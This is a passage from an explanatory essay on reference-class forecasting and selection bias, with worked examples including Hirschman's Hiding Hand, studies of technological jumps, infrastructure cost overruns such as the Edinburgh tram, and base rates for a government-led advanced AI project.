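Hirschman was also at the centre of a much longer dispute about selected cases. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he drew on 11 projects financed by the World Bank to argue that ignorance of difficulties can be useful. He wrote that planners underestimate both how hard a project will be and their own ability to solve problems. The two errors roughly cancel out, and people start worthwhile projects they would not otherwise have dared to attempt. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand.

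Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 per cent of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere, imported pulp, used timber and looked into faster-growing species. He argued that the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the problem.

Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), used a biographer's study of Hirschman's field notes to show how Hirschman had collected his evidence. Many of the project managers Hirschman interviewed told him that their projects had failed, but he kept looking for things that had worked. A colleague who read the draft objected that it covered only cases where planners had underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected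 successes", but he did not say so in the book. Several of the projects he counted as successes, including the paper mill, failed soon after he finished his study.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea against a database of 2,062 large projects, mostly infrastructure. On average, costs were 39 per cent above the estimate and benefits 10 per cent below it. Both figures were available for 327 projects, and in 22 per cent of these the benefits exceeded their estimate by a larger proportion than the costs did. They attributed the other 78 per cent to a "Malevolent Hiding Hand", which hides both high costs and low benefits. They pointed out that anyone could pick projects from the same data to support Hirschman. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark, for example, cost 45 per cent more than planned but had benefits 90 per cent above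 the estimate.

The averages are strong evidence against Hirschman's view of the typical project, but the 78 per cent figure exaggerates the case. It includes every project whose benefit overrun was no larger than its cost overrun, so a project that met both estimates exactly would count as malevolent. So would some projects that turned out better than planned. Suppose planners expect to spend 100 and gain 200, but spend 140 and gain 250. The net gain has risen from 100 to 110, yet costs overran by 40 per cent and benefits by only 25. The remaining 22 per cent can overstate the support for Hirschman, because it can include projects that met no unexpected difficulty.

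Hirschman's defenders argued that the test measured the wrong thing. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called it a straw man. He argued that comparing costs with first-year benefits left out projects' unintended effects and managers' creativity in solving problems. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepted that Hirschman had too little evidence, but wanted to count a project's wider effects on a country's development. Lepenies (2018) thought it was a mistake to judge qualitative scholarship by a large statistical sample.

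Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Hirschman had written that people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency. That answers Lepenies on the main point, though Hirschman's account of the mechanism could still be right for some projects. Flyvbjerg also cited a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist, usually add 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. Transport projects may be a poor guide to the wider effects of a country's first paper mill, but neither Room nor Ika had shown that these effects were larger outside transport.

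Ika also collected his own data, asking World Bank supervisors to recall a project and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. Across 161 projects, the Hiding Hand was four times as common as the planning fallacy, which appeared in only 3 per cent. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember projects too favourably, and that Ika had counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure but 4 to 7 as success. The uneven scale cannot explain much of the result. Random ratings would have produced about four Hiding Hand projects for every three cases of the planning fallacy, far short of four to one. Memory is the more serious problem, since supervisors were judging projects they had reason to remember kindly. Even on Ika's figures, the Hiding Hand appeared in only about 13 per cent of projects.

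A later study, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins's *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023), estimated the benefits of 43 dams over a 40-year life instead of relying on memory or first-year figures. Fourteen dams (33 per cent) had significant cost overruns but were still worth more than they cost, with a combined gain of $11.3 billion. Nine (21 per cent) had overruns and lost a total of $2.3 billion.

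But a dam can be worth building despite a cost overrun even if its benefits are no larger than expected. The study's tables show that only seven of the fourteen had benefits that overran by a larger proportion than costs. That is 16 per cent of all 43 dams, close to Flyvbjerg's one in five. The study also finds that the average benefit overrun was larger than the average cost overrun. But this comparison selects on the outcome, because each average includes only the dams that had that kind of overrun.

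The evidence favours Flyvbjerg on how often the Hiding Hand operates, because no count on either side finds it in a majority of projects. Whether ignorance does more good than harm is harder to settle, since a few very valuable projects could outweigh many disappointing ones. Hirschman's argument also depends on projects that accurate forecasts would have stopped. To test it, researchers would need to find projects that planners rejected because they foresaw the difficulties, and estimate what those projects would have been worth, but all of these studies looked only at projects that went ahead.

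### Lists of flops

Sceptics can make the same mistake by citing only failures. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein mention James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about grand schemes that failed, as a gloomy counterpart to Hirschman's. Readers can learn from Scott's book how such schemes go wrong, but not how often.

In the example of 100 programmes, a sceptic's list of five failures is even weaker evidence than an advocate's list of five successes. At least 60 failures would be likely whether the success rate was 5 or 40 per cent, so anyone could find five, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Five failures drawn at random, however, would favour the lower rate by (0.95/0.60)⁵, or about 10 to 1. A picked list would need about 70 failures to be strong evidence. The same reasoning applies to lists of failed AI forecasts or of technologies that caused disasters. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a crash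 every year will look impressive to anyone who checks only the years with crashes.

Some projects could be listed as either successes or failures. Thiel and Grabher (2023), in *Abolish, Accept, Apply*, describe the Sydney Opera House as probably the most prominent of the "great planning disasters" in Peter Hall's book, but also as a sign that naivety can produce miracles. Anyone compiling such a list should therefore decide what counts as success before looking at the cases.

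### Questions to ask about a list

A reader can start by asking who else tried. The best source is a record made before the outcomes were known, such as a list of grants, contracts or companies entering a market. If no record of the failures survives, a fair sample of successes can still help, provided the reader knows how common the supposed cause was among all attempts. Lifchits and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. If 30 per cent of successful programmes had a single powerful director, but only 10 per cent of all programmes did, then programmes with such a director succeeded at three times the average rate.

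A company that studied a technology and decided against it will also be missing from the list of failed projects, yet its reasons may apply to the new proposal. Leaving out such cases can bias a comparison in either direction. If the companies that stayed away were right that their projects were hopeless, the projects that went ahead will make success look easier than it is for a typical idea. If they were too cautious, the record will leave out successes that could have happened.

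Finally, the reader should ask whether the advocate could have made the same list if the claim were false. For a rough answer, the reader can multiply the number of attempts by the success rate a sceptic would expect. If there were 300 attempts and the sceptic expects 3 per cent to succeed, there should be about nine successes. A list of five would then give the sceptic almost no new evidence, whereas a list of 20 would be hard for the sceptic to explain.

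## Building a reference class by a stated rule

A forecaster who distrusts a list of famous cases can instead count outcomes across a reference class. The main difficulty is choosing the class, because anyone who can pick the cases freely can get almost any base rate. The remedy is to write a selection rule so precise that an opponent who followed it would end up with nearly the same cases.

### The procedure

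Suppose that a government plans a prototype fusion power plant and wants to know how likely it is to open on time.

1. *Define the outcome and the deadline.* The plant could "succeed" by opening, by producing more power than it uses or by selling electricity at a profit. The forecaster chooses one of these and a date, so that two people with the same facts would score a case in the same way.
2. *Describe the case as it looks at the moment of decision.* Kahneman asked Fox about teams at the same stage as their own. Likewise, if ministers have only a design and a cost estimate, the forecaster should follow past projects from the day they had only that. Anything that people learned later, such as that a contractor went bankrupt, cannot help define the class.
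3. *Write the membership rule before looking at outcomes.* One rule might be "every energy demonstration plant that a national government agreed to fund between 1970 and 2010, at a cost of more than $500 million in today's money". Most forecasters will already know how a few famous plants turned out, so it helps to publish the rule, with a reason for each cut-off, before collecting the rest.
4. *Choose a sampling frame that somebody compiled for another purpose.* The sampling frame is the list from which the forecaster draws the members of the class. Old budget documents would serve, but a history of energy breakthroughs would not.
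5. *Code every case.* Coding means turning each project's history into a table entry such as "opened late". Ideally a second person codes the same cases without seeing the first person's entries, and the forecaster reports how often they disagreed. Cases with poor records stay in the table. If 10 of 40 plants opened on time, 20 did not and 10 left no usable records, the success rate is somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent.
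6. *Report the distribution and its uncertainty.* Ministers need to know how late the late plants were, as well as how many were late. With full records and 10 successes among 40 plants, the base rate is 25 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 40 per cent. The interval allows only for chance, so a poor sampling frame or careless coding could put the true rate outside it.

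### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

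size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last data point

In their example, a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

They called a jump "large" if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the past rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from the past trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

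The one-third figure doesn't show how often technologies in general make such jumps, because the researchers sought out technologies that might have jumped. AI Impacts (2019) explains that they started from about ninety suggestions, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They wanted to find jumps and learn when they happen, so they followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. AI Impacts disclosed this selection on the outcome and called the result a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends.

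Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to supply the missing denominator by taking 50 technologies, including aviation, condoms and roller coasters, from a general Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors presumably did not choose entries with jumps in mind. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate for big jumps of 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 14 to 37 per cent.

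He also gave a lower figure of 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent. For this, he assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would turn out to be large and robust if someone investigated them as thoroughly as AI Impacts had.

In the comments on Sempere's study, a member of the AI Impacts team explained how the figures fit together. The AI Impacts researchers started with technologies that someone suspected had jumped, quickly picked out the promising ones, and then collected data and measured them. Their 32 per cent is the share of promising cases in which measurement confirmed a jump. Sempere's 24 per cent is roughly the share of all technologies that would have looked promising. Multiplying the two gives about 8 per cent (0.24 × 0.32).

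| Figure | Starting group | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (Sempere) | Technologies on a general list | A big jump looks plausible after a quick look |
| 32% (AI Impacts) | Trends that already looked promising | A large, robust jump after measurement |
| About 8% (both combined) | Technologies on a general list | A large, robust jump after measurement |

The multiplication works only if the cases that looked promising to Sempere were like those that looked promising to AI Impacts. The two studies overlapped on eight technologies, which allows a rough check. AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. If we leave out one that Sempere had marked only as a "maybe", the rate is three in seven, or 43 per cent, which would raise the combined figure to about 10 per cent. Sempere replied that the sample was too small to distinguish 43 per cent from 32 per cent. If the true rate were 32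 per cent, the chance of finding two jumps among eight technologies would be 28 per cent, and the chance of finding three would be 27 per cent.

The AI Impacts researcher also asked what counts as one technology. Robotics includes many inventions that could each produce a jump, while condoms include far fewer. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each (5 of 21 broad entries and 7 of 29 narrow ones), but the samples are too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

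The deadline matters even more, because Sempere's 24 per cent is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's whole history. Leaving out printing, he found that among technologies with big jumps, the first came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. He inferred a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for technologies that jump at all. The chance that a technology on his list would make its first big jump in a particular decade is then about 0.24 × 10 per cent, or 2.4 per cent. This estimate is rough, since the average leaves out technologies that have not yet made a big jump but may still do so.

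### Disputes over coding and measurement

Sempere was the only coder, and he warned that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. Another researcher later reviewed the 12 big jumps and accepted only about five without serious reservations, which would cut the base rate from 24 to about 10 per cent. He thought Sempere had found a jump in petroleum use, which happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one and need not mean a jump in people's ability to heat a home or travel. He also doubted the transistor jump, because the design Sempere credited was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor.

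The critic was partly answering a different question, namely which jumps resembled something that might happen in AI. Still, a second coder working from a written definition would have revealed these disagreements before Sempere calculated a percentage. The critic could go through the entries because Sempere had published one for each technology. In that table, Sempere had marked the transistor as a "maybe" but still counted it among the 12. Another reader noticed that the three totals in an early version added up to 60 technologies instead of 50, because the number of maybes was wrong.

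One commenter made a more basic objection, that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress is almost useless. He argued that with enough hindsight and digging in archives, people can find some measure on which any development looks smooth. He thought it better to ask whether progress was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere answered that he had not looked for smooth measures, and that if he had missed any jumps, the true rate of jumps would be even higher.

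AI Impacts' findings support part of the objection. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships if that trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself was increasing. So the forecaster should choose the measure to suit the decision. For someone planning a city's defences, energy per unit of weight matters more than cost, because it determines what a single aircraft can destroy.

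As one reader pointed out, measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a technology's performance doubles every century, a sudden doubling is a jump of about 100 years. If it doubles every two years, a 100-year jump would take 50 doublings at once, which is about a quadrillion-fold improvement. Reporting how many times better the new version was, alongside the number of years, would make slow and fast fields easier to compare.

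Given these disputes, 8 per cent is a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its history. The true figure could easily be half or twice that. The 32 per cent figure is useful for the narrower question of how often a suspected jump turns out to be real once someone collects the data.

### Flyvbjerg's method for public works

Public works are easier to study because governments record what they planned to spend and usually what they spent. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct their project estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to provide the data for transport.

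They divided projects into types and used statistical tests to check that the risk of a cost overrun was similar within each type. They then calculated an uplift, the percentage planners should add to an estimate to have a given chance of staying within budget. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) also gives the average inflation-adjusted overruns.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance | Average overrun |
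|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 20.4% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 33.8% |

A forecaster should report more than one number. For example, a typical bridge or tunnel overruns its budget by much less than a typical railway, but it needs almost the same uplift for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 per cent uplift for funders with many projects, since savings on one can pay for overruns on another. But the average overrun is higher than this uplift for all three types, because a few projects have very large overruns. A funder who added only 15 per cent to every road budget would probably run short overall, so the average overrun is a better guide for a large portfolio. A city paying for a single railway should consider the 80 per cent uplift or a higher one. Flyvbjerg also warns that contractors may spend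 a generous reserve simply because it is there, and suggests tight contracts to prevent this.

### The Edinburgh tram

These uplifts were first used in practice in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2 of a new tram system in Edinburgh. The promoters, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail class, which contained 46 projects according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), pointed to larger uplifts. Arup calculated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80 per cent chance. Arup thought even these figures might be low, because the plans were still at an early stage.

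This forecast is not comparable with the tram's final cost because the two are for different projects. The city did not build Line 2 as a separate project. In December 2007 the promoters presented a final business case for a line from the airport to Newhaven. They estimated the cost at £498 million and claimed a 90 per cent chance of staying within it.

The Edinburgh tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. A public inquiry under Lord Hardie put the best estimate of the cost at £835.7 million (The Edinburgh Reporter, 2023). The official figure of £776.7 million was too low because the council had charged some of the costs to other budgets and left out the cost of borrowing. According to The Herald, the council later spent another £207.3 million extending the line to Newhaven.

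The inquiry asked Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier to examine how the promoters had allowed for risk. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the promoters at first classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a class that consisted of three road projects in the Treasury's data. Official guidance put light rail in the "non-standard" class, which had 13 projects and a starting uplift of 66 per cent instead of 44. The promoters then cut the 44 per cent to 24, arguing that they were managing their risks well.

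By the final business case they had dropped the optimism uplift and relied instead on their own analysis of the project's risks. This allowed an extra 15 per cent of construction costs for a 90 per cent chance of staying within budget, whereas the rail class suggested an extra 70 per cent or so for the same chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought this mattered more than the choice between standard and non-standard engineering, which by then made a difference of only three percentage points under the guidance.

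The promoters looked at seven other light-rail systems in Britain and Ireland and found no overrun above 25 per cent. Seven cases are too few to support a claim about the worst tenth of projects. If one project in ten overran by more than 25 per cent, the chance of seeing none among seven would be 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 projects. The promoters also measured these overruns from the contract award price, whereas overruns in the rail class were measured from the earlier decision to build.

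Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's overrun at 52 per cent after inflation, between the 50th and 80th percentiles for rail. That is worse than most but not exceptional, since six per cent of the 63 light-rail projects in their newer data had overruns of 143 per cent or more. The 52 per cent is only approximate, though. Dividing the £776.7 million cost by the £512 million budget at the end of contract negotiations gives the same percentage without adjusting for inflation, and Lord Hardie's best estimate of the cost would give 63 per cent. Both figures compare the cost of a shortened line with the budget for a full one. On either figure, the rail class seems to have been a much better guide than the promoters' analysis, but one tram project cannot show that the whole distribution was right.

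The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2023) includes a recommendation that officials add a specific class for light rail and update the data at least every five years. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had advised first testing whether a narrower class was justified. They found light rail statistically similar to other rail, so using only light-rail projects would discard useful information.

### The larger database and its critics

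Flyvbjerg has since extended his database to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. By his count, 47.9 per cent came in on budget or better, 8.5 per cent did so and were also on time, and 0.5 per cent met both tests and delivered the promised benefits. This is striking evidence that large projects seldom do everything their promoters say. The figures are less useful as a base rate for a particular project, because they combine types with very different risks and count a project that finishes a week late as a failure. It would also help to know how many projects had records of all three outcomes. In the earlier version that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used to test the hiding hand, only about one in six had figures for both costs and benefits.

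Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, criticised the data behind Flyvbjerg's early work on transport. One of their main objections was that he measured overruns from the decision to build, when plans are still rough. Much of what he counted as an overrun could then be the cost of later changes to the project's scope rather than a sign of optimism or deceit. They preferred to measure from later in the process, which gives smaller overruns.

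Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied that politicians choose a project based on the estimate at the decision to build, so that is the estimate to test. They also accused the critics of mixing inconsistent starting points and using data with the extreme cases removed. Flyvbjerg's starting point is the better one for anyone deciding whether to approve a project, but a company bidding for a construction contract needs overruns measured from the contract price. Neither set of figures is enough to establish why costs rose.

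The reply does less to settle how projects got into the database. As with his IT projects, requiring usable records may favour well-managed organisations, which would make the true picture even worse. But disasters also leave records, because they attract auditors and inquiries. Lord Hardie's report on the tram runs to 957 pages, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. Outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is stronger. For example, Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite "Authors' Database" as the source of their light-rail figures and do not list the 63 projects.

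### A record sheet

Anyone who presents a base rate should publish enough detail for an opponent to repeat the count, which usually fits on one page. The table below shows what that page should contain, using Sempere's study of jumps as an example.

| What to record | Sempere's study |
|---|---|
| Outcome and deadline | A "big" jump at any time in a technology's history, with no numerical threshold |
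| New case and decision date | Future progress in AI, with no particular decision in view |
| Membership rule | Technologies from the list below |
| Sampling frame and its original purpose | A Wikipedia list of histories of technology, written for general readers |
| Cases coded and cases missing | 50 coded, none missing |
| Coders and disagreements | One coder, who knew the purpose; a critic later disputed more than half of the big jumps |
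| Result and uncertainty | 12 of 50, or 24%, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 37% |
| Later adjustments | About 8% for large, robust jumps, assuming that a third of the 12 would qualify |
| Coder's interests | An interest in technological jumps, which he disclosed |
| Data | Public, with an entry for every technology |

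## Choosing between reference classes that disagree

An opponent can accept every entry on a record sheet and still object that the forecaster counted the wrong kind of case. A prototype fusion plant is an energy project, a government project and a first attempt at something difficult, and each description fits a different set of past cases. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates.

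### A problem for every theory of probability

The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. To estimate how long he will live, an insurer could look at all men, at Englishmen aged fifty or over, or at people with tuberculosis, and would get a different answer each time.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who coined the term "reference class", advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule doesn't help an insurer who has good figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for people with tuberculosis, but none for fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower.

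Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that no theory of probability escapes the reference class problem. The problem is most obvious for people who define a probability as a share of some class, since they have to say which class. But people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief still need a rule for which evidence should fix the belief. Hájek thinks a theory without such a rule avoids the problem only by offering no guidance for decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief does not solve the problem.

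*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then 37, would live. Male life expectancy in North Korea was 68. Kim's father had lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother had died at 46. Another forecaster might look instead at dictators of small countries, or at dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was killed by rebels. Kim is the only member of that last class. The essay concludes that every reference class depends on a model of the world. Here the model is a view of what is likely to kill Kim. Family history is useful if the main danger is illness, but other dictators are a better guide if it is a coup.

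### Why the closest match may not be the best

A narrow class usually resembles the new case more closely, but it contains fewer cases, so chance has more influence on its base rate. The typical error of a base rate, used as an estimate for the new case, is

√(gap² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true rate for the class, *n* is the number of cases, and the gap is the difference between *p* and the new case's true chance.

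Suppose a project's true chance of success is 40 per cent. A broad class of 100 projects has a true success rate of 50 per cent, so the typical error in using it to estimate the project's chance is √(0.10² + 0.25/100), or 11 percentage points. A narrow class has the same true rate as the project but only eight members, so its typical error is √(0.24/8), or 17 points. The broad class therefore gives the better estimate, even though it matches the project less closely. The narrow class would need about 20 members to be as accurate.

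Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) set a minimum class size of 20 in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*. They warn that a small class of very similar cases can bring back the bias that the outside view is meant to remove. Forecasters can't calculate the best class size, because they would need to know the true chance they are trying to estimate.

### Five classes for a government AI project

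Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence drew mainly on the years before the Manhattan Project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used counts of past cases to study a similar question in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked how likely a government-led project is to build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the US builds one by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop development and also acquires the finished model, so buying a system that a company has already built doesn't count.

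They collected 35 past American innovations and sorted them into five classes.

| Class | Selection rule | Examples left out as not purely American | Government-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | US models with over 1,000 citations that the research group Epoch AI considers historically significant | None listed | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | A 2005 list of technologies with many uses and wide economic effects | Electricity, railways, cars | 40% |
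| Dual-use technologies | A 2014 list of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | Human Genome Project, chlorine gas | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A 2021 list of feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build | Steam engine, antibiotics, CRISPR gene editing | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Projects in a cost database that took more than 0.1% of US GDP | None listed | 78% |

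The researchers started all the classes from lists that other people compiled, including one that Tom Davidson made for his estimate of when AGI might arrive, but chose the cut-offs for citations and cost themselves. Most of the lists contain only technologies that somebody built. For many questions that would be selection on the outcome, but here the researchers assume that somebody will build AIR-10 and ask only who will.

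The exclusions can raise or lower the government's share. Private companies did much of the work on railways and cars, so leaving them out probably raises the government's share of general-purpose technologies. The Human Genome Project was largely a government effort, so leaving it out probably lowers the government's share of dual-use technologies.

The percentages also show that the classes are small and overlap. If the percentages come from simple counts, the class with 23 per cent must have at least 13 members (3 of 13), and the other four must have at least 5, 7, 8 and 9. These minimums add up to 42, but the study has only 35 innovations, so some must belong to more than one class. The atomic bomb, for example, seems to fit the rules for dual-use technologies, ambitious science and megaprojects.

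Chance could account for much of the disagreement because the classes are so small. If the AI class has 13 members and the megaproject class has nine, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 8 to 50 per cent for AI and about 45 to 94 per cent for megaprojects. The two extremes probably differ, but there is little basis for ranking the three classes in between.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also built a tool for combining the classes. With equal weights, it gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88 per cent. This is higher than the five shares' plain average of 52 per cent because the tool used a regression. It estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use, changes the government's share, and predicted the result for a technology with all five features. Probably none of the 35 innovations had all five, since no AI model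 on the list is likely to have cost 0.1 per cent of GDP. The 59 per cent is therefore an extrapolation beyond the recorded cases.

### How far the data moved the forecasters

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. They made their own forecasts, saw one another's forecasts and the data on the five classes, and then discussed their disagreements. Their final forecasts averaged 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. The professional forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40 per cent.

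Eight of the 11 wrote that the class data had led them to raise their forecasts. Three mentioned megaprojects, two dual-use technologies and one ambitious science. None mentioned the AI class, the only class whose rate was below the group's final average.

Even so, the participants changed their forecasts by fairly small amounts on average. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that first forecasts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9), but this alone is weak evidence that people moved little. The figure would have been 100 per cent if all 11 had raised their forecasts by 20 points. The participants' intervals did not narrow either, averaging 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end.

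The participants did not necessarily neglect the base rates. Most of the forecasts people would make anyway are compatible with an interval of 21 to 88 per cent. The participants also had reasons that the historical data did not cover. Four thought that the government would prefer to support private developers, and four thought that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. But they had also made a forecast before they saw the data, which may have made them reluctant to change it. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the data to half the participants before their first forecast.

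Another result suggests that the class data had some effect. Participants also estimated the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, this time without seeing any class data. Their average was 46 per cent, 31 points below the simple average of the classes, which was 77 per cent. Their main forecast was closer to its simple average of 52 per cent, with a gap of 18 points. The comparison is only suggestive because the two questions are different.

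### Reference class tennis

Someone who expects private companies to build AIR-10 could cite only the 23 per cent for past AI developments, and an opponent could reply with the 78 per cent for megaprojects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side serves its favourite class. He gives three criteria:

- There are many possible classes, and everyone in the argument has a different favourite.
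- The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all.
- The speaker cites the class in order to end the discussion, as if to say that it always happens like that.

Yudkowsky applied these criteria to an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. By Yudkowsky's account, Karnofsky expected powerful AI to be like other software that advises its users, such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky thought the first criterion clearly applied, because other people had compared AI with quite different things. On the second, he argued that Google Maps is much more like the review site Yelp than either is like powerful AI, but accepted that this was debatable. He found only small and forgivable traces of the third.

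One critic replied that the label is itself a way to win the game, because a person can declare that the new case belongs to the class of things best understood through their details and then ignore the history of similar cases. Another pointed out that the definition of tennis already includes bad reasoning, so anyone who applies the word to an argument from past cases has to show separately that its reasoning is bad.

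The critics are right that the label does not replace an argument. The first criterion describes the reference class problem, which affects every forecast, and the third concerns how people conduct the debate. Only the second gives a reason to doubt the base rate, and only if the difference affects the outcome. So a critic of the megaproject class should name a relevant difference. For example, governments may have led most megaprojects because few companies could afford them. If so, and if AI companies can raise such sums themselves, the 78 per cent figure is a poor guide.

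*Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful for related problems. Following this rule makes it harder to invent a class to suit one argument. It would not have settled the AIR-10 question, though, because general-purpose and dual-use technologies are both established categories and their rates differ by 17 points.

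### Reporting a range or an average

The simplest response to disagreement is to report the estimate from every class, which in the AIR-10 study gives a range of 23 to 78 per cent. A decision maker can then check whether the best choice changes within that range. Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommend preparing for both government and private development. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a trained AI system runs on, would probably be useful whoever builds it. A range is less helpful when the best choice depends on which estimate is right, and anyone can widen the range by adding another class.

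Muehlhauser recommends combining several reference classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting for what is known about the case. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class.

The error of an average is never larger than the average error of the estimates that go into it. Averaging therefore protects a forecaster from relying entirely on the worst class, though it sometimes does worse than the best one. But the weights can matter as much as the data. Giving the AI class half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other four lowers the AIR-10 figure from 52 to 41 per cent, while dropping the AI class raises it to almost 60 per cent. Overlap is another problem, because an innovation that belongs to three classes counts three times in the average.

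### Weighting cases by similarity

A forecaster can also put all the cases together and weight each one by its similarity to the new case:

forecast = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Here *y* is the outcome of a past case and *s* is its similarity score. Suppose three films earned $20 million, $60 million and $100 million, and their similarity scores with a planned film are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted forecast is $76 million, compared with an unweighted average of $60 million.

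In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman asks whether a film's reference class is the same director's films or similar films. With similarity scores, the forecaster can include both.

Lovallo and colleagues tested the idea on film revenue forecasts, in a companion to their study of private-equity decisions. Their method, similarity-based forecasting, combines elements of reference class forecasting with case-based decision making, in which people judge an option by how similar past cases turned out. It produced better forecasts than regression models.

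Theising and colleagues object that the choice of similar cases in this research was subjective, so cases that come easily to mind may have had too much influence. Strategists can reduce this risk by asking people who don't know the outcomes to score the similarities. Weighting is practical with a few dozen cases, but with so few it is hard to check whether the weights improve the forecast.

### Testing classes on held-out cases

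With enough records, a forecaster can find out which kind of class works best by testing each kind on cases whose outcomes weren't used to build the forecast. Theising and colleagues did this for sales growth, using data on 21,808 US companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company in each year, they built a class of companies from earlier years whose later growth was already known at the time of the forecast. They compared the spread of growth rates in that class with the company's actual growth. If the forecasts are sound, a tenth of companies should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distribution, half in the lower half, and so on.

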